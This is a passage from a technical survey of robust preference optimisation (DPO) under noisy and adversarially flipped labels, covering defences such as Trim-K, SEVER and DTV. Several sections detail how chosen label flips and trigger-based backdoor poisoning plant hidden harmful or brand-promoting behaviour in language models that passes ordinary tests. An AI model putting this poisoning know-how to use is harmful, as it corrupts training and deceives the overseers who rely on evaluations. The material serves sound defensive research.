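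The cap limits a flipped pair's influence but never removes it. The resulting loss is linear up to the threshold and logistic beyond it, so it is a convex potential, and Long and Servedio's negative result also applies to R3M. Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This requires the share of wrong labels to shrink towards zero, and there is little reason to expect that when the same kind of annotators label more pairs.

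FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, can reverse a pair because its gradient changes sign when the pair's predicted flip probability ε exceeds 1/2. It uses the same label probability as RW-DPO but sets w to 1 − ε, and a logistic regression predicts ε for each pair. Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the clean-label solution if the predicted flip probabilities are right.

In one test, Pythia-1B trained with FA-DPO ranked 98.8% of clean HH-Golden pairs correctly after 40% of the training labels were flipped, compared with 58.6% for DPO. But the test favoured FA-DPO, because a logistic model chose the flips and FA-DPO then fitted a logistic model based on length to find them. FA-DPO also uses only the size of the length difference, not which answer is longer, so it can't represent annotators who make mistakes only when the better answer is shorter.

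*PLC-DPO* mixes three losses for every pair. One uses the label as given, one reverses it, and one treats the pair as a tie and keeps its margin small. The mixture depends on how the pair's margin compares with a running average. The method has no theoretical guarantee. In an experiment without added flips, removing the reversing loss lowered its average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 51.6%. Discounting uncertain pairs without reversing them or treating them as ties gave 53.4%. RW-DPO later matched PLC-DPO without reversing any pair, so reversal may not be essential.

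Semi-DPO replaces suspect labels with new ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* for image generators, where one picture in a pair may be prettier and the other closer to the request. They first train a model on pairs where the criteria agree. That model then relabels the conflicting pairs, and training continues on its labels. They prove that reducing several criteria to one label produces conflicting gradients, which explains why the original labels cause trouble but doesn't guarantee that the new ones are right.

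### Judging labels with a model trained on them

The problem with these methods is that they judge a label with a model that learned from the same labels, or from others like them. For FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues proved that the language model reaches the right solution if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the estimates of those probabilities converge quickly if the language model is already accurate. They didn't prove that the two can correct each other from a bad start. At a flip rate of 20% on HH-Golden, they got accuracies of 97% to 99% when they first trained the flip model on its own, and 77% to 85% when they didn't.

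RW-DPO has the same weakness. Reversing all of a model's preferences and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the probability of the recorded labels unchanged. Only the penalty and the initial DPO training favour the solution that treats most labels as correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, for a log-linear policy, RW-DPO recovers the right direction and the clear-cut flips even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. But the proof assumes that the initial fit is already close to the right direction and that margins grow faster than log n. It covers settings that let the method reverse pairs, but not the settings used for the language model.

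Random flips usually let a model learn the right preference early in training, because they shorten the mean difference without changing its direction. Flips that depend on content may prevent this. For example, if annotators should judge relevance but always choose the longer answer, every label fits a preference for length, and a model that learns this preference will not identify any labels as wrong. If only some annotators do this, the model may still learn the bias early, and the method will then give less weight to correct labels, as Dr. DPO can.

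Delaying corrections helps avoid mistakes early in training. In *PLC-DPO*, the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of all correction. With 20% flips, extending the initial phase of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. Waiting too long is risky because a model that has memorised a wrong label no longer contradicts it. Waiting also doesn't help against a bias that the model shares with its reference model, a limitation *PLC-DPO* acknowledges. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem when a model supplies new labels. A biased labeller errs in a consistent direction, so training on its labels can pull the model towards the labeller's preferences instead of people's.

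Sincere minority preferences can look like labeling errors. Suppose 100 annotators compare a brisk answer with a leisurely one, and 70 prefer the brisk one. DPO settles at a margin of 0.85, a preference of 70%. If a method gives the 30 minority labels a weight of 0.8, as RW-DPO does for a pair with s = −1.2, the margin rises to 2.6, a preference of 93%. The minority labels then contradict the model more strongly, which can lower their weights further. Below a weight of 0.77, the margin grows without limit.

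Used alone, ROPO's sigmoid loss would, with unlimited data, turn any majority, even one of 60%, into a certainty. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because softer preferences might help a model avoid discriminating against minorities. PLC-DPO's tie loss is meant for pairs without a clear winner, but its weight is only slightly higher when people disagree. On MultiPref, the weight averaged 0.081 when annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they were divided.

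Yeh and colleagues relabelled part of HH-RLHF and found that differences in taste are common. With one label per pair, a method cannot reliably distinguish a minority preference from a careless mistake.

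## Flips chosen by an adversary

A deliberately flipped label looks the same as a careless mistake or a minority opinion. An adversary who can flip K labels can choose the ones that do the most harm, so the flip rate alone is a poor measure of the damage. Random flips leave the expected mean difference pointing in the right direction only because they are independent of the texts, so there is no such guarantee when an adversary chooses flips based on the texts.

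### What one flip does

Take a log-linear policy and a correctly labelled pair with difference vector v and margin z. The pair's DPO gradient is −β σ(−z) v. A flip reverses the signs of both v and z, which makes the gradient β σ(z) v. The change is therefore

β σ(z) v + β σ(−z) v = βv,

because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, build their analysis on this identity. The shift βv doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, so it is the same at every moment of training.

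This fits the earlier finding that flipped pairs gain weight as the model learns. A flip removes a correct push, which shrinks over time, and adds a wrong push, which grows by the same amount.

The same flip changes a mean difference over N pairs by −2v/N. It changes DPO's average gradient by βv/N, and because training moves against the gradient, this adds a push along −v to every step. The flip therefore shifts both methods in the same direction, and averaging has no built-in protection against chosen flips. Only an uncentred principal direction is unchanged by the flip.

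The two methods can still respond differently to the flips. The mean moves once, while DPO's parameters keep moving until the gradients of the other pairs balance the shift caused by the flips. How far the parameters move therefore depends on the rest of the data.

In a full language model, the shift is β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and it changes as the model trains. Yang and colleagues also show that the shift is constant when training a linear reward model, as it is in log-linear DPO, so fitting a reward model first doesn't avoid the problem.

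### Ten flips out of a hundred

Suppose 100 preference pairs have two features, relevance and length, in that order. The difference vector is (1, 0) for sixty pairs, (1, 4) for twenty and (1, −4) for the other twenty, so the mean is (1, 0).

Ten random flips give an expected mean of (0.8, 0), which is shorter but points the same way. In a single draw, the second coordinate is typically about 0.15 away from zero, which tilts the mean by 11 degrees. If an adversary flips ten of the pairs in which the better answer is much shorter, the mean becomes (0.8, 0.8). This mean is tilted 45 degrees towards length and ranks all twenty pairs of that kind wrongly. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the tilt from 10% random flips would fall to about 1 degree, but the tilt from 10% chosen flips would still be 45 degrees.

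Log-linear DPO starts along the same tilted mean but partly recovers with enough training. Ten pairs of the attacked kind still have correct labels, which contradict the ten flipped ones, so the margin for that kind settles near zero and the final direction is 14 degrees from relevance. If the adversary flips all twenty, DPO ranks pairs of that kind wrongly, as the mean does.

### How many flips an attack needs

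Suppose the adversary wants training to end at certain target parameters. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at the target, summed over all pairs. Training settles there only if the flips cancel g, so their shifts must add up to −g. Yang and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most 1, which makes v at most 2 long and each shift at most 2β. The attack therefore needs at least

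|g| / (2β)

flips. If the adversary is content to leave a remaining gradient of length e, the minimum falls to (|g| − e)/(2β).

The same argument applies to a mean difference. In the example, the mean moves by 0.825 and the longest difference vector has length 4.12, so the attack needs at least 100 × 0.825 / (2 × 4.12) = 10 flips, which is the number the adversary used.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attack may need more of them. This is true for a fixed g, but g is a sum of pair gradients that are proportional to β. Without a penalty on the weights, the two factors of β cancel, and β affects the bound only through the margins at the target. In experiments, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, instead found that a lower β made Llama 2 7B more vulnerable, which they attribute to the model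 being free to move further from its reference.

A pair's feature size matters mainly relative to that of the other pairs. Doubling every feature vector while keeping the margins fixed doubles both g and the largest possible shift, so the minimum stays the same. But flipping a pair of nearly identical answers has almost no effect because their difference vector v is short, while a few pairs with very long difference vectors can account for much of the possible damage.

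An attack also needs more flips if their shifts point in different directions. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of K flips can cancel g if

|g|² > B² (K + cK(K − 1)),

where B is the length of the largest shift and c is the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two difference vectors. For K = 100, the shifts can add up to at most 100B if c is 1, 46B if c is 0.2, and 10B if all the vectors are at right angles. Two near-duplicate pairs are enough to bring c close to 1, so on real data this condition will often add little to the simpler bound.

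Yang and colleagues also ran a test on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. After seven flips, the trained policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the adversary's target. However, they had constructed a target that seven flips could reach, so the test doesn't show how many flips it would take to reach other targets.

### Removing the pairs that matter most

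A flip reverses v but can't change its length, so even without knowing whether a pair's label is correct, a developer can calculate how much harm flipping it would do. The same three researchers based a defence on this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). Their method, Trim-K, scores every pair by β|v| before training, removes the K highest-scoring pairs, and runs DPO on the rest. The developer has to supply K as an upper limit on the number of flips.

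Unlike the methods in the previous section, Trim-K is not designed to find the flipped pairs. In the example with 100 pairs, setting K to 40 removes all forty long vectors, including the ten flipped ones, and the mean of the rest is (1, 0). Setting K to 10, the true number of flips, removes only ten of the forty equally long vectors. On average, 2.5 of those ten are flipped, and the mean still leans about 39 degrees towards length.

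Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives those with high scores less weight. The pair with rank r among the K highest scores gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), and every other pair keeps a weight of 1. The method reduces to Trim-K when τ is very small and to DPO when τ is very large. With the researchers' settings of K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair has a weight of 0.09, and the K highest-scoring pairs keep 38% of their weight on average.

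### What the guarantee is worth

Trimming can make the gradient differ from that of DPO on the full clean dataset in two ways. It introduces a bias, because discarding pairs changes the average gradient even if every label is correct. Some flips may also survive among the pairs that remain. Let S be the sum of the K removed scores and δ the highest score left. For Trim-K, the researchers prove that

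bias from trimming ≤ (Kδ + S)/N,

surviving damage ≤ Kδ/(N − K).

The bound on damage from the remaining flips holds because there are at most K of them, each shifts the sum by at most δ, and the average now covers N − K pairs. The bias bound uses the fact that the norm of a pair's gradient never exceeds the pair's score.

For Soft-Trim-K, let W be the sum of all the weights. The surviving damage is at most the sum of the K largest weighted scores, divided by W. The bias is at most (A + B)/W, where A is the sum of each downweighted pair's score times the weight it lost, and B is the total lost weight times the average score.

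These bounds hold for any K flips, even those chosen by an adversary who knows the defence. But K flips can shift the average gradient of undefended DPO by at most S/N, which is never more than Trim-K's bias bound alone, so the formulas don't prove that trimming helps in the worst case. Trimming helps when the removed pairs are similar enough to the remaining ones to keep the actual bias far below its bound. The researchers note that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

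The proof turns the bound on gradients into a bound on parameters using the curvature m of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss pulls the parameters back when they drift. If the bias and the surviving damage add up to at most Δ, the parameters stay within Δ/m of those of a clean run, however long training lasts. The KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much their answer probabilities differ, is then at most (Δ/m)²/2.

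This part of the guarantee is loose, and it assumes that training stays within some distance R of the reference model. In the researchers' main experiment, which uses 384 features and β = 1, the curvature m is at most 1/384 if training uses every dimension, so the bound on the parameters is at least 384 times the gradient error. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|² raises the curvature to m + λ, but it also adds a bias of up to λR, because it holds the model near the reference even when the labels are right.

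### Where trimming helps

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from SHP, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped. A frozen text encoder supplied the features, and DPO trained only a linear score on them. The table gives the KL divergence from a model trained by DPO on clean labels, computed over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower is better. The "longest vectors" attack flipped the labels of exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The targeted attack aimed to produce a model as far from the reference as the clean solution, but in the opposite direction. WDPO and KLDPO are designed for preferences that change between training and use.

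| Method | No flips | Random | Longest vectors | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO + penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K + penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K + penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
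| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K does best when the flips fall on the longest vectors, because it then removes all of them. The remaining 0.018 is entirely bias, and Trim-K gets the same result when it removes 48,000 pairs from clean data. Soft-Trim-K has a bias of only 0.007 on clean data, but it removes less of the attack.

Under random flips, the score contains no information about which labels are wrong, and only about 30% of the pairs that Trim-K removes are flipped. Trim-K's small advantage over DPO is within the variation between runs.

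Trimming alone makes the damage from the targeted attack worse. Trim-K removed 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped pairs along with 27,768 correct ones, so a quarter of the remaining labels were still wrong. It also discarded many of the correct pairs that most influenced the model.

rDPO goes from the best result under random flips to the worst under the targeted attack, even though it received the true flip rate both times. Repeating the earlier subtraction with rDPO's weights shows that one flip shifts its gradient by βv/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5βv at ε = 0.3. rDPO makes up for random flips by amplifying the average push of the labels, and the adversary has turned that average. Dr. DPO favours the flipped pairs once the model has learned from them, as it can with flips that favour one kind of answer.

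The penalty accounts for most of the improvement under the targeted attack. It reduces DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowers that by only another 9%. Much of this protection may come from the model learning less from the labels. The adversary's target was 40.3 units from the clean solution, and the reference model was halfway between them, about 20.2 units from each. Trim-K with the penalty ended 21.2 units from the clean solution, so by this measure a developer would have done slightly better to keep the reference model than to train on the flipped labels. WDPO and KLDPO score close to 0.1 in every column, which may mean that they also learn little from any labels, including correct ones.

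The researchers repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three runs. These divergences cover only two answers per prompt, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Flips | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | DPO + penalty | Trim-K + penalty | Soft-Trim-K + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
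| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

At 30% flips, the penalty again provides nearly all the protection. At 5%, it does more harm than the attack, and plain DPO does about as well as any other method. The researchers also fixed the true share of flips at 20% and chose K by comparing each model with the clean one, a comparison that a developer under attack couldn't make. For the versions without a penalty, the best K was zero in 16 of 18 runs.

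A further test replaced the linear score with a small neural network. With this network, the shift from a flip changes during training, so scores calculated at the start go out of date. With 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106.

### Poisoned language models

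Most experiments on language models test backdoors, where the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase or topic, called the trigger. The adversary adds the trigger to some prompts and flips their labels, so these attacks change the text as well as the labels. The trigger gives the flipped pairs a shared feature that clean pairs lack, so few correct labels counteract what the model learns about it.

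Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on 42,537 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF about harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over data with 0.5% of the pairs (about 212) poisoned, Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger scored 3.42 if the adversary had chosen the pairs and 2.26 if they were random. With random pairs, the score reached 3.43 only when 4% of the data was poisoned. After two passes, pairs chosen by the adversary at 0.5% had raised the score to only 2.09, so training for fewer passes gave some protection.

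Attacks without a trigger had to corrupt far more of the data. On Mistral 7B, flipping a chosen 25% of the pairs did about as much harm as flipping a random 50%, which leaves no information in the labels. The most damaging pairs for Llama 2 7B hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, so an adversary who doesn't know which model will be trained on the data may lose much of the advantage of choosing which pairs to flip.

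Models vary widely in how easily they pick up a backdoor. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 of them with DPO. They rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of HH-RLHF to mention a company or a political topic. With the trigger present, the share of answers that mentioned the company or topic rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

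In a second attack, Fu and colleagues flipped labels on 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers worse in one respect. With the trigger, a reward model's score for helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but its score for honesty never fell by more than 12. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally in both attacks, so ordinary tests would probably not reveal the problem.

Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate grows roughly linearly with the poisoned share, so the rate itself rises faster as the share increases. For Llama 3 8B and one car brand, their fit gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no poisoned pairs, 0.25% when 1% of pairs are poisoned and 4.5% at 3%. This suggests that a minimal amount of poisoned data has little effect, although they conclude that it can change a model substantially.

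Changing the loss made little difference in their comparison on Llama 2 7B. The attack lowered the target scores by 30.0 points on average for DPO and 28.6 for rDPO. IPO, a related loss designed to overfit less, had the smallest drop at 22.7 points, but its behaviour without the trigger changed more than DPO's.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to prefer the planted answers in the training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts.

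### DPO compared with reward-model training

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% of preference pairs they had to poison to attack DPO with the roughly 4% that earlier work needed for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLHF commonly uses after fitting a reward model. But the attack on DPO also needed about 4% when the poisoned pairs were picked at random, so most of the difference comes from selecting which pairs to poison. They note that selecting pairs by their reward gap had not made the earlier attack on PPO more efficient.

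Theoretical results differ for an adversary who adds new pairs instead of flipping labels. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many pairs an adversary must add to reach a target policy. The results suggest that the further the target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference compared with RLHF. The analysis covers linear rewards and log-linear policies. It also assumes that the adversary knows the whole training setup and can write answers with any difference vector, so the conclusion may not apply to flips in a language model.

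The most direct comparison is in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models on the same part of HH-RLHF to make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. On Qwen3-1.7B, flipping 2% of the DPO pairs made the attack succeed every time. Flipping 5% of the pairs used for the reward model and PPO had no meaningful effect.

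PPO may resist the attack because it learns from the model's own answers. If the model always refuses, a corrupted reward model has no harmful answers to reward, whereas DPO trains directly on the harmful answers in the pairs. The rest of the experiment supports this explanation. Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, and Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned some of those. Clean DPO or PPO afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. But poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples made the 5% of flipped pairs in the PPO data effective, although neither had worked alone. For DPO, about 22 poisoned refusals reduced the share of flipped pairs needed for near-certain success from 2% to 1% or less.

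## Filtering gradients by their principal direction

A developer can also combine the two families of methods by training on the gradients of individual pairs but using a statistic of all the gradients to decide which pairs to keep. Researchers in robust statistics built such filters around 2018 to protect models against planted data. Flipped labels are harder for these filters to detect than planted data, because at the start of training a flip reverses the direction of a pair's gradient without changing its length.

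### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, describe a filter that works with almost any method that minimises a loss:

1. Fit the model to all the data as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each one.
4. Find the principal direction of these centred gradients.
5. Score each example by the squared projection of its centred gradient on that direction.
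6. Remove some of the highest-scoring examples, refit the model, and return to step 2.

In the version with a guarantee, SEVER stops when the scores add up to less than a threshold. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and removes every example with a score above it, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of the examples in each of a few rounds.

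A few bad examples can move a fit far only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which produces an unusually large variance in that direction. Suppose a small share ε of bad examples shifts the average gradient by Δ. Their gradients must then lie about Δ/ε away from the others in that direction, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. If the filter leaves no direction with a variance above a few times the normal level σ², the remaining shift is at most a few times σ√ε. With 1% bad examples, σ√ε is 0.1σ.

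This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but a filter based on length is much weaker in high dimensions. If gradients have a standard deviation of σ in each of 5,000 directions, an ordinary gradient is about 71σ long. If 1% of the gradients were planted, all with that length and pointing the same way, they would pass a length check and shift the average by 0.71σ. They would also raise the variance in their direction to about 50 times its normal level, so SEVER would find them.

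The theorem assumes that the clean gradients' variance is at most σ² in every direction, for all parameter values. SEVER then finds, with probability at least 0.9, a point where the gradient of the clean loss is at most of order σ√ε. If the loss isn't convex, such a point may still be a poor solution. For the logistic loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4). Reducing the bad data from 1% to 0.01% lowers ε^(1/4) only from 0.32 to 0.1.

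The experiments used small datasets and linear models. One task was to predict the activity of drug candidates from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples. After the researchers added 10% planted examples, the mean squared error rose from 1.23 on clean data to 1.42 with SEVER and to between 1.51 and 2.33 with the other defences. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they mainly removed good examples, which gave the planted ones more weight.

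The other task was recognising spam among emails from the energy company Enron. With 1% planted emails, SEVER's error was at most 7.4%, while the other defences had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. The error on clean data was 3%. With 3% planted emails, SEVER's error reached 13.5% under the worst attack. After the first fit, the model classified some planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter couldn't detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering brought the error back to 7.4% or less.

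### A robust average at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, apply the correction during training. Gradient descent follows the average gradient, so they replace that average with a robust mean estimator at every step. For planted data, their estimator first discards gross outliers, then uses singular value decomposition to split the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. Planted examples can hardly shift the average in the low-variance half, so the estimator uses the plain average there. It repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until only one dimension remains.

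Diakonikolas and colleagues had also considered filtering at every step of gradient descent, but found that the filter rarely removed anything and took more computation than the step itself.

Prasad and colleagues' guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, and their estimator needs the share of bad data as an input. A language model's loss isn't convex. Even a logistic loss flattens out as the parameters grow, so Prasad and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded region for logistic regression.

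In one experiment, they did flip the labels of one class among the outliers. As the number of dimensions grew, ordinary logistic regression got almost every test example wrong, while the robust method's error grew only in proportion to the share of outliers. But they also greatly increased the spread of the outliers' features, which would make the outliers stand out whatever their labels.

### Why random flips are hard to detect

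In a log-linear policy with β = 1, every pair's gradient at the reference model is −v/2, and flipping the pair's label changes it to v/2. The sum of the outer products vvᵀ stays the same, as it does in ProFS. If SEVER did not centre the gradients, each pair's score would therefore stay the same however many labels an adversary flipped.

Centring makes the scores depend on the labels, but only through the average gradient. If g is the average gradient with clean labels, the earlier covariance formula means that random flips at a rate ε add 4ε(1 − ε)|g|² to the variance along g and nothing at right angles to it. At a flip rate of 10%, the added variance is 0.36|g|². The same holds for a full language model at the start of DPO.

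This increase is easy to miss if individual gradients vary by much more than the length of their average. Suppose g has length 1 and the clean gradients have a standard deviation of 3 along it. Flipping 10% of the labels raises the variance from 9 to 9.36. If the variance is larger than this in some direction perpendicular to g, such as one related to answer length, SEVER will mostly score the pairs along that direction instead.

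Filtering would help little even with the correct direction. If the gradients are normally distributed and the filter removes the 10% of pairs with the largest squared projections on g, about 15% of the removed pairs are flipped, compared with 10% if it removed pairs at random. The theorem also covers flips, but here σ√ε is at least 3 × √0.1 = 0.95, so the error it permits is about as large as the average gradient. Quantum entropy scoring, another method based on unusual variance, often found no outliers in steering data either.

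### Chosen flips can turn the filter against correct labels

In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the adversary flipped ten of the twenty pairs in which the better answer is much shorter. This tilted the mean difference by 45 degrees towards length. The table gives SEVER's scores at the reference model, calculated from the difference vectors. Scores calculated from the gradients would be a quarter as large but would rank the pairs in the same order.

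| Number of pairs | Recorded difference vector (relevance, length) | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | (1, 0) | correct | 0.7 |
| 20 | (1, 4) | correct | 10.0 |
| 10 | (−1, 4) | flipped | 11.5 |
| 10 | (1, −4) | correct | 23.0 |

The ten highest scores belong to the correctly labelled pairs that contradict the attack. The flips moved the average towards length, so these pairs lie farthest from it. Removing them increases the tilt from 45 to 60 degrees. The attack also lowers the variance of the length coordinate from 6.4 to 5.8, so a filter that removes pairs only when variance is unusually high is less likely to remove any.

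### Filtering after the fit

SEVER computes its scores after fitting the model, when flipped pairs may be easier to find. If all correct pairs have the same margin, then after training with 10% random flips, correct pairs have a weight of 0.1 and flipped pairs have a weight of 0.9. Scores depend on the square of the gradient, so a flipped pair scores 81 times as high as a correct pair with the same difference vector.

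Here the filter can detect flipped pairs because their gradients are longer, so the principal direction adds little. The DPO loss would identify them just as well, and methods such as ROPO already use it. As before, a single label isn't enough to distinguish a flipped pair from an honest choice of the worse answer, because both get large weights. If a flexible model has memorised a flipped label, the pair's gradient is close to zero and the filter misses it, as with the correctly classified spam.

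In the example with chosen flips, the margin of the attacked pairs approaches zero after long training. The ten flipped pairs and the ten correct pairs of that kind then have nearly equal weights and opposite gradients, so squaring the projections gives them almost the same score.

### Separate treatment for features and labels

Theoretical work on preference learning handles the two kinds of corruption separately. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an adversary change a share ε of the pairs in any way, including both the labels and the features of what the annotators compared. Their basic method has three steps:

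1. Rescale the difference vectors using a robust estimate of their covariance, and remove outliers with a spectral filter, which looks for unusual variance. This step ignores the labels.
2. Fit a reward model to the share 1 − ε of the remaining pairs whose labels it finds most probable. Alternate between choosing these pairs and refitting the model.
3. Use the reward model to choose a policy, with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

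So the spectral filter protects against altered features, and step 2 handles flipped labels by fitting the model only to labels it finds plausible.

The guarantees assume that rewards and state changes are linear in known features and that ε is known. The better the data covers the possible behaviours, the faster the loss in performance shrinks as ε falls. If the difference vectors vary enough in every direction, the loss is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, it is proportional to √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 1%, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by terms that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. Mandal and colleagues ran simulations only in a grid world and left language models for future work.

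### Filters that use the sign

SEVER does not seem to have been tested on preference pairs for language models. The closest method is Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), from *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). DTV computes the dot product of each pair's gradient with the average gradient of the current batch and drops the pair if the result is negative. Because DTV uses the sign of the dot product rather than its square, flipping a pair's label can change whether the pair is dropped.

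In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 3, this test would drop 63% of the flipped pairs and 37% of the correct ones, if the batch were large enough to give the right average direction. It would lower the share of flipped pairs from 10% to about 6%, but would discard 40% of the data.

The average also contains the pair's own gradient, which adds its squared length divided by the batch size to the dot product. If single gradients are 30 times as long as g, this adds 900/256 = 3.5 in a batch of 256 pairs. The other pairs contribute only about −0.8 for a typical flipped pair, so DTV would keep the flipped pair. A second version, DTV-Loo, leaves the pair's own gradient out of the average.

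Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and ran each setting five times. The table gives the final accuracy on clean test pairs. "Low margin" is a simpler filter that drops the 10% of pairs with the lowest DPO margins.

| Corrupted pairs | DPO | Low margin | DTV | DTV-Loo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| 20% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 44.1% | 52.0% |

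DTV-Loo clearly did best at 40% corruption, but the corruption involved more than flipped labels. Jia and colleagues kept each corrupted pair's prompt, replaced both answers with answers to other prompts, and labelled a generally worse one as the winner. Randomly flipping 40% of labels shouldn't push accuracy below one half, so the replacement answers probably did additional harm.

The better accuracy didn't carry over to other tests. On the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that tests whether a model recognises answers that follow precise instructions, DTV-Loo scored 45.6% after 40% corruption, compared with 56.4% for DPO. This result is puzzling, because DPO scored only 49.4% without any corruption. On two tests of the models' own answers, the differences were small.

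DTV relies on most gradients in a batch pointing in a useful direction. In the example with chosen flips, the ten correct pairs that contradict the attack have a negative dot product with the tilted mean, while the flipped pairs have a positive one. DTV would therefore drop those ten pairs and keep the flipped ones, as SEVER would at the reference model.

Comparing a training pair's gradient with the gradient of trusted data avoids relying on the corrupted average. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how giving a training pair slightly more weight would change a reward model's loss on a trusted set. The estimate is the dot product of the pair's gradient with the trusted set's gradient, after a correction for the curvature of the loss.

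Llama 3 8B was trained on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF after 6.6% of the labels were flipped to favour longer answers. The filter scored a randomly chosen flipped pair as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time. For flips that favoured flattery, the figure was 71%. Other detectors that score pairs, including one based on distance from the trusted examples, reached about 60%.

Min and colleagues then applied the method to the original labels. Among the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores, people judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 among 100 random pairs. The method worked with as few as 50 trusted pairs, but those pairs had to suit the problem. To detect the preference for long answers, the researchers used pairs whose winning answers were helpful and short. With trusted pairs from another dataset, the figure of 80% fell to 62%.

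### Where spectral filters work

Spectral filters are much better suited to planted texts that share an unusual feature. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a study of backdoors, explains that a shared trigger makes the internal representations of poisoned examples more alike, which creates a dominant direction. Suppose clean examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction, and the 1% of examples that are planted have a component of 10. The planted examples double the variance along that direction and score about 98 each, while a typical clean example scores about 1.

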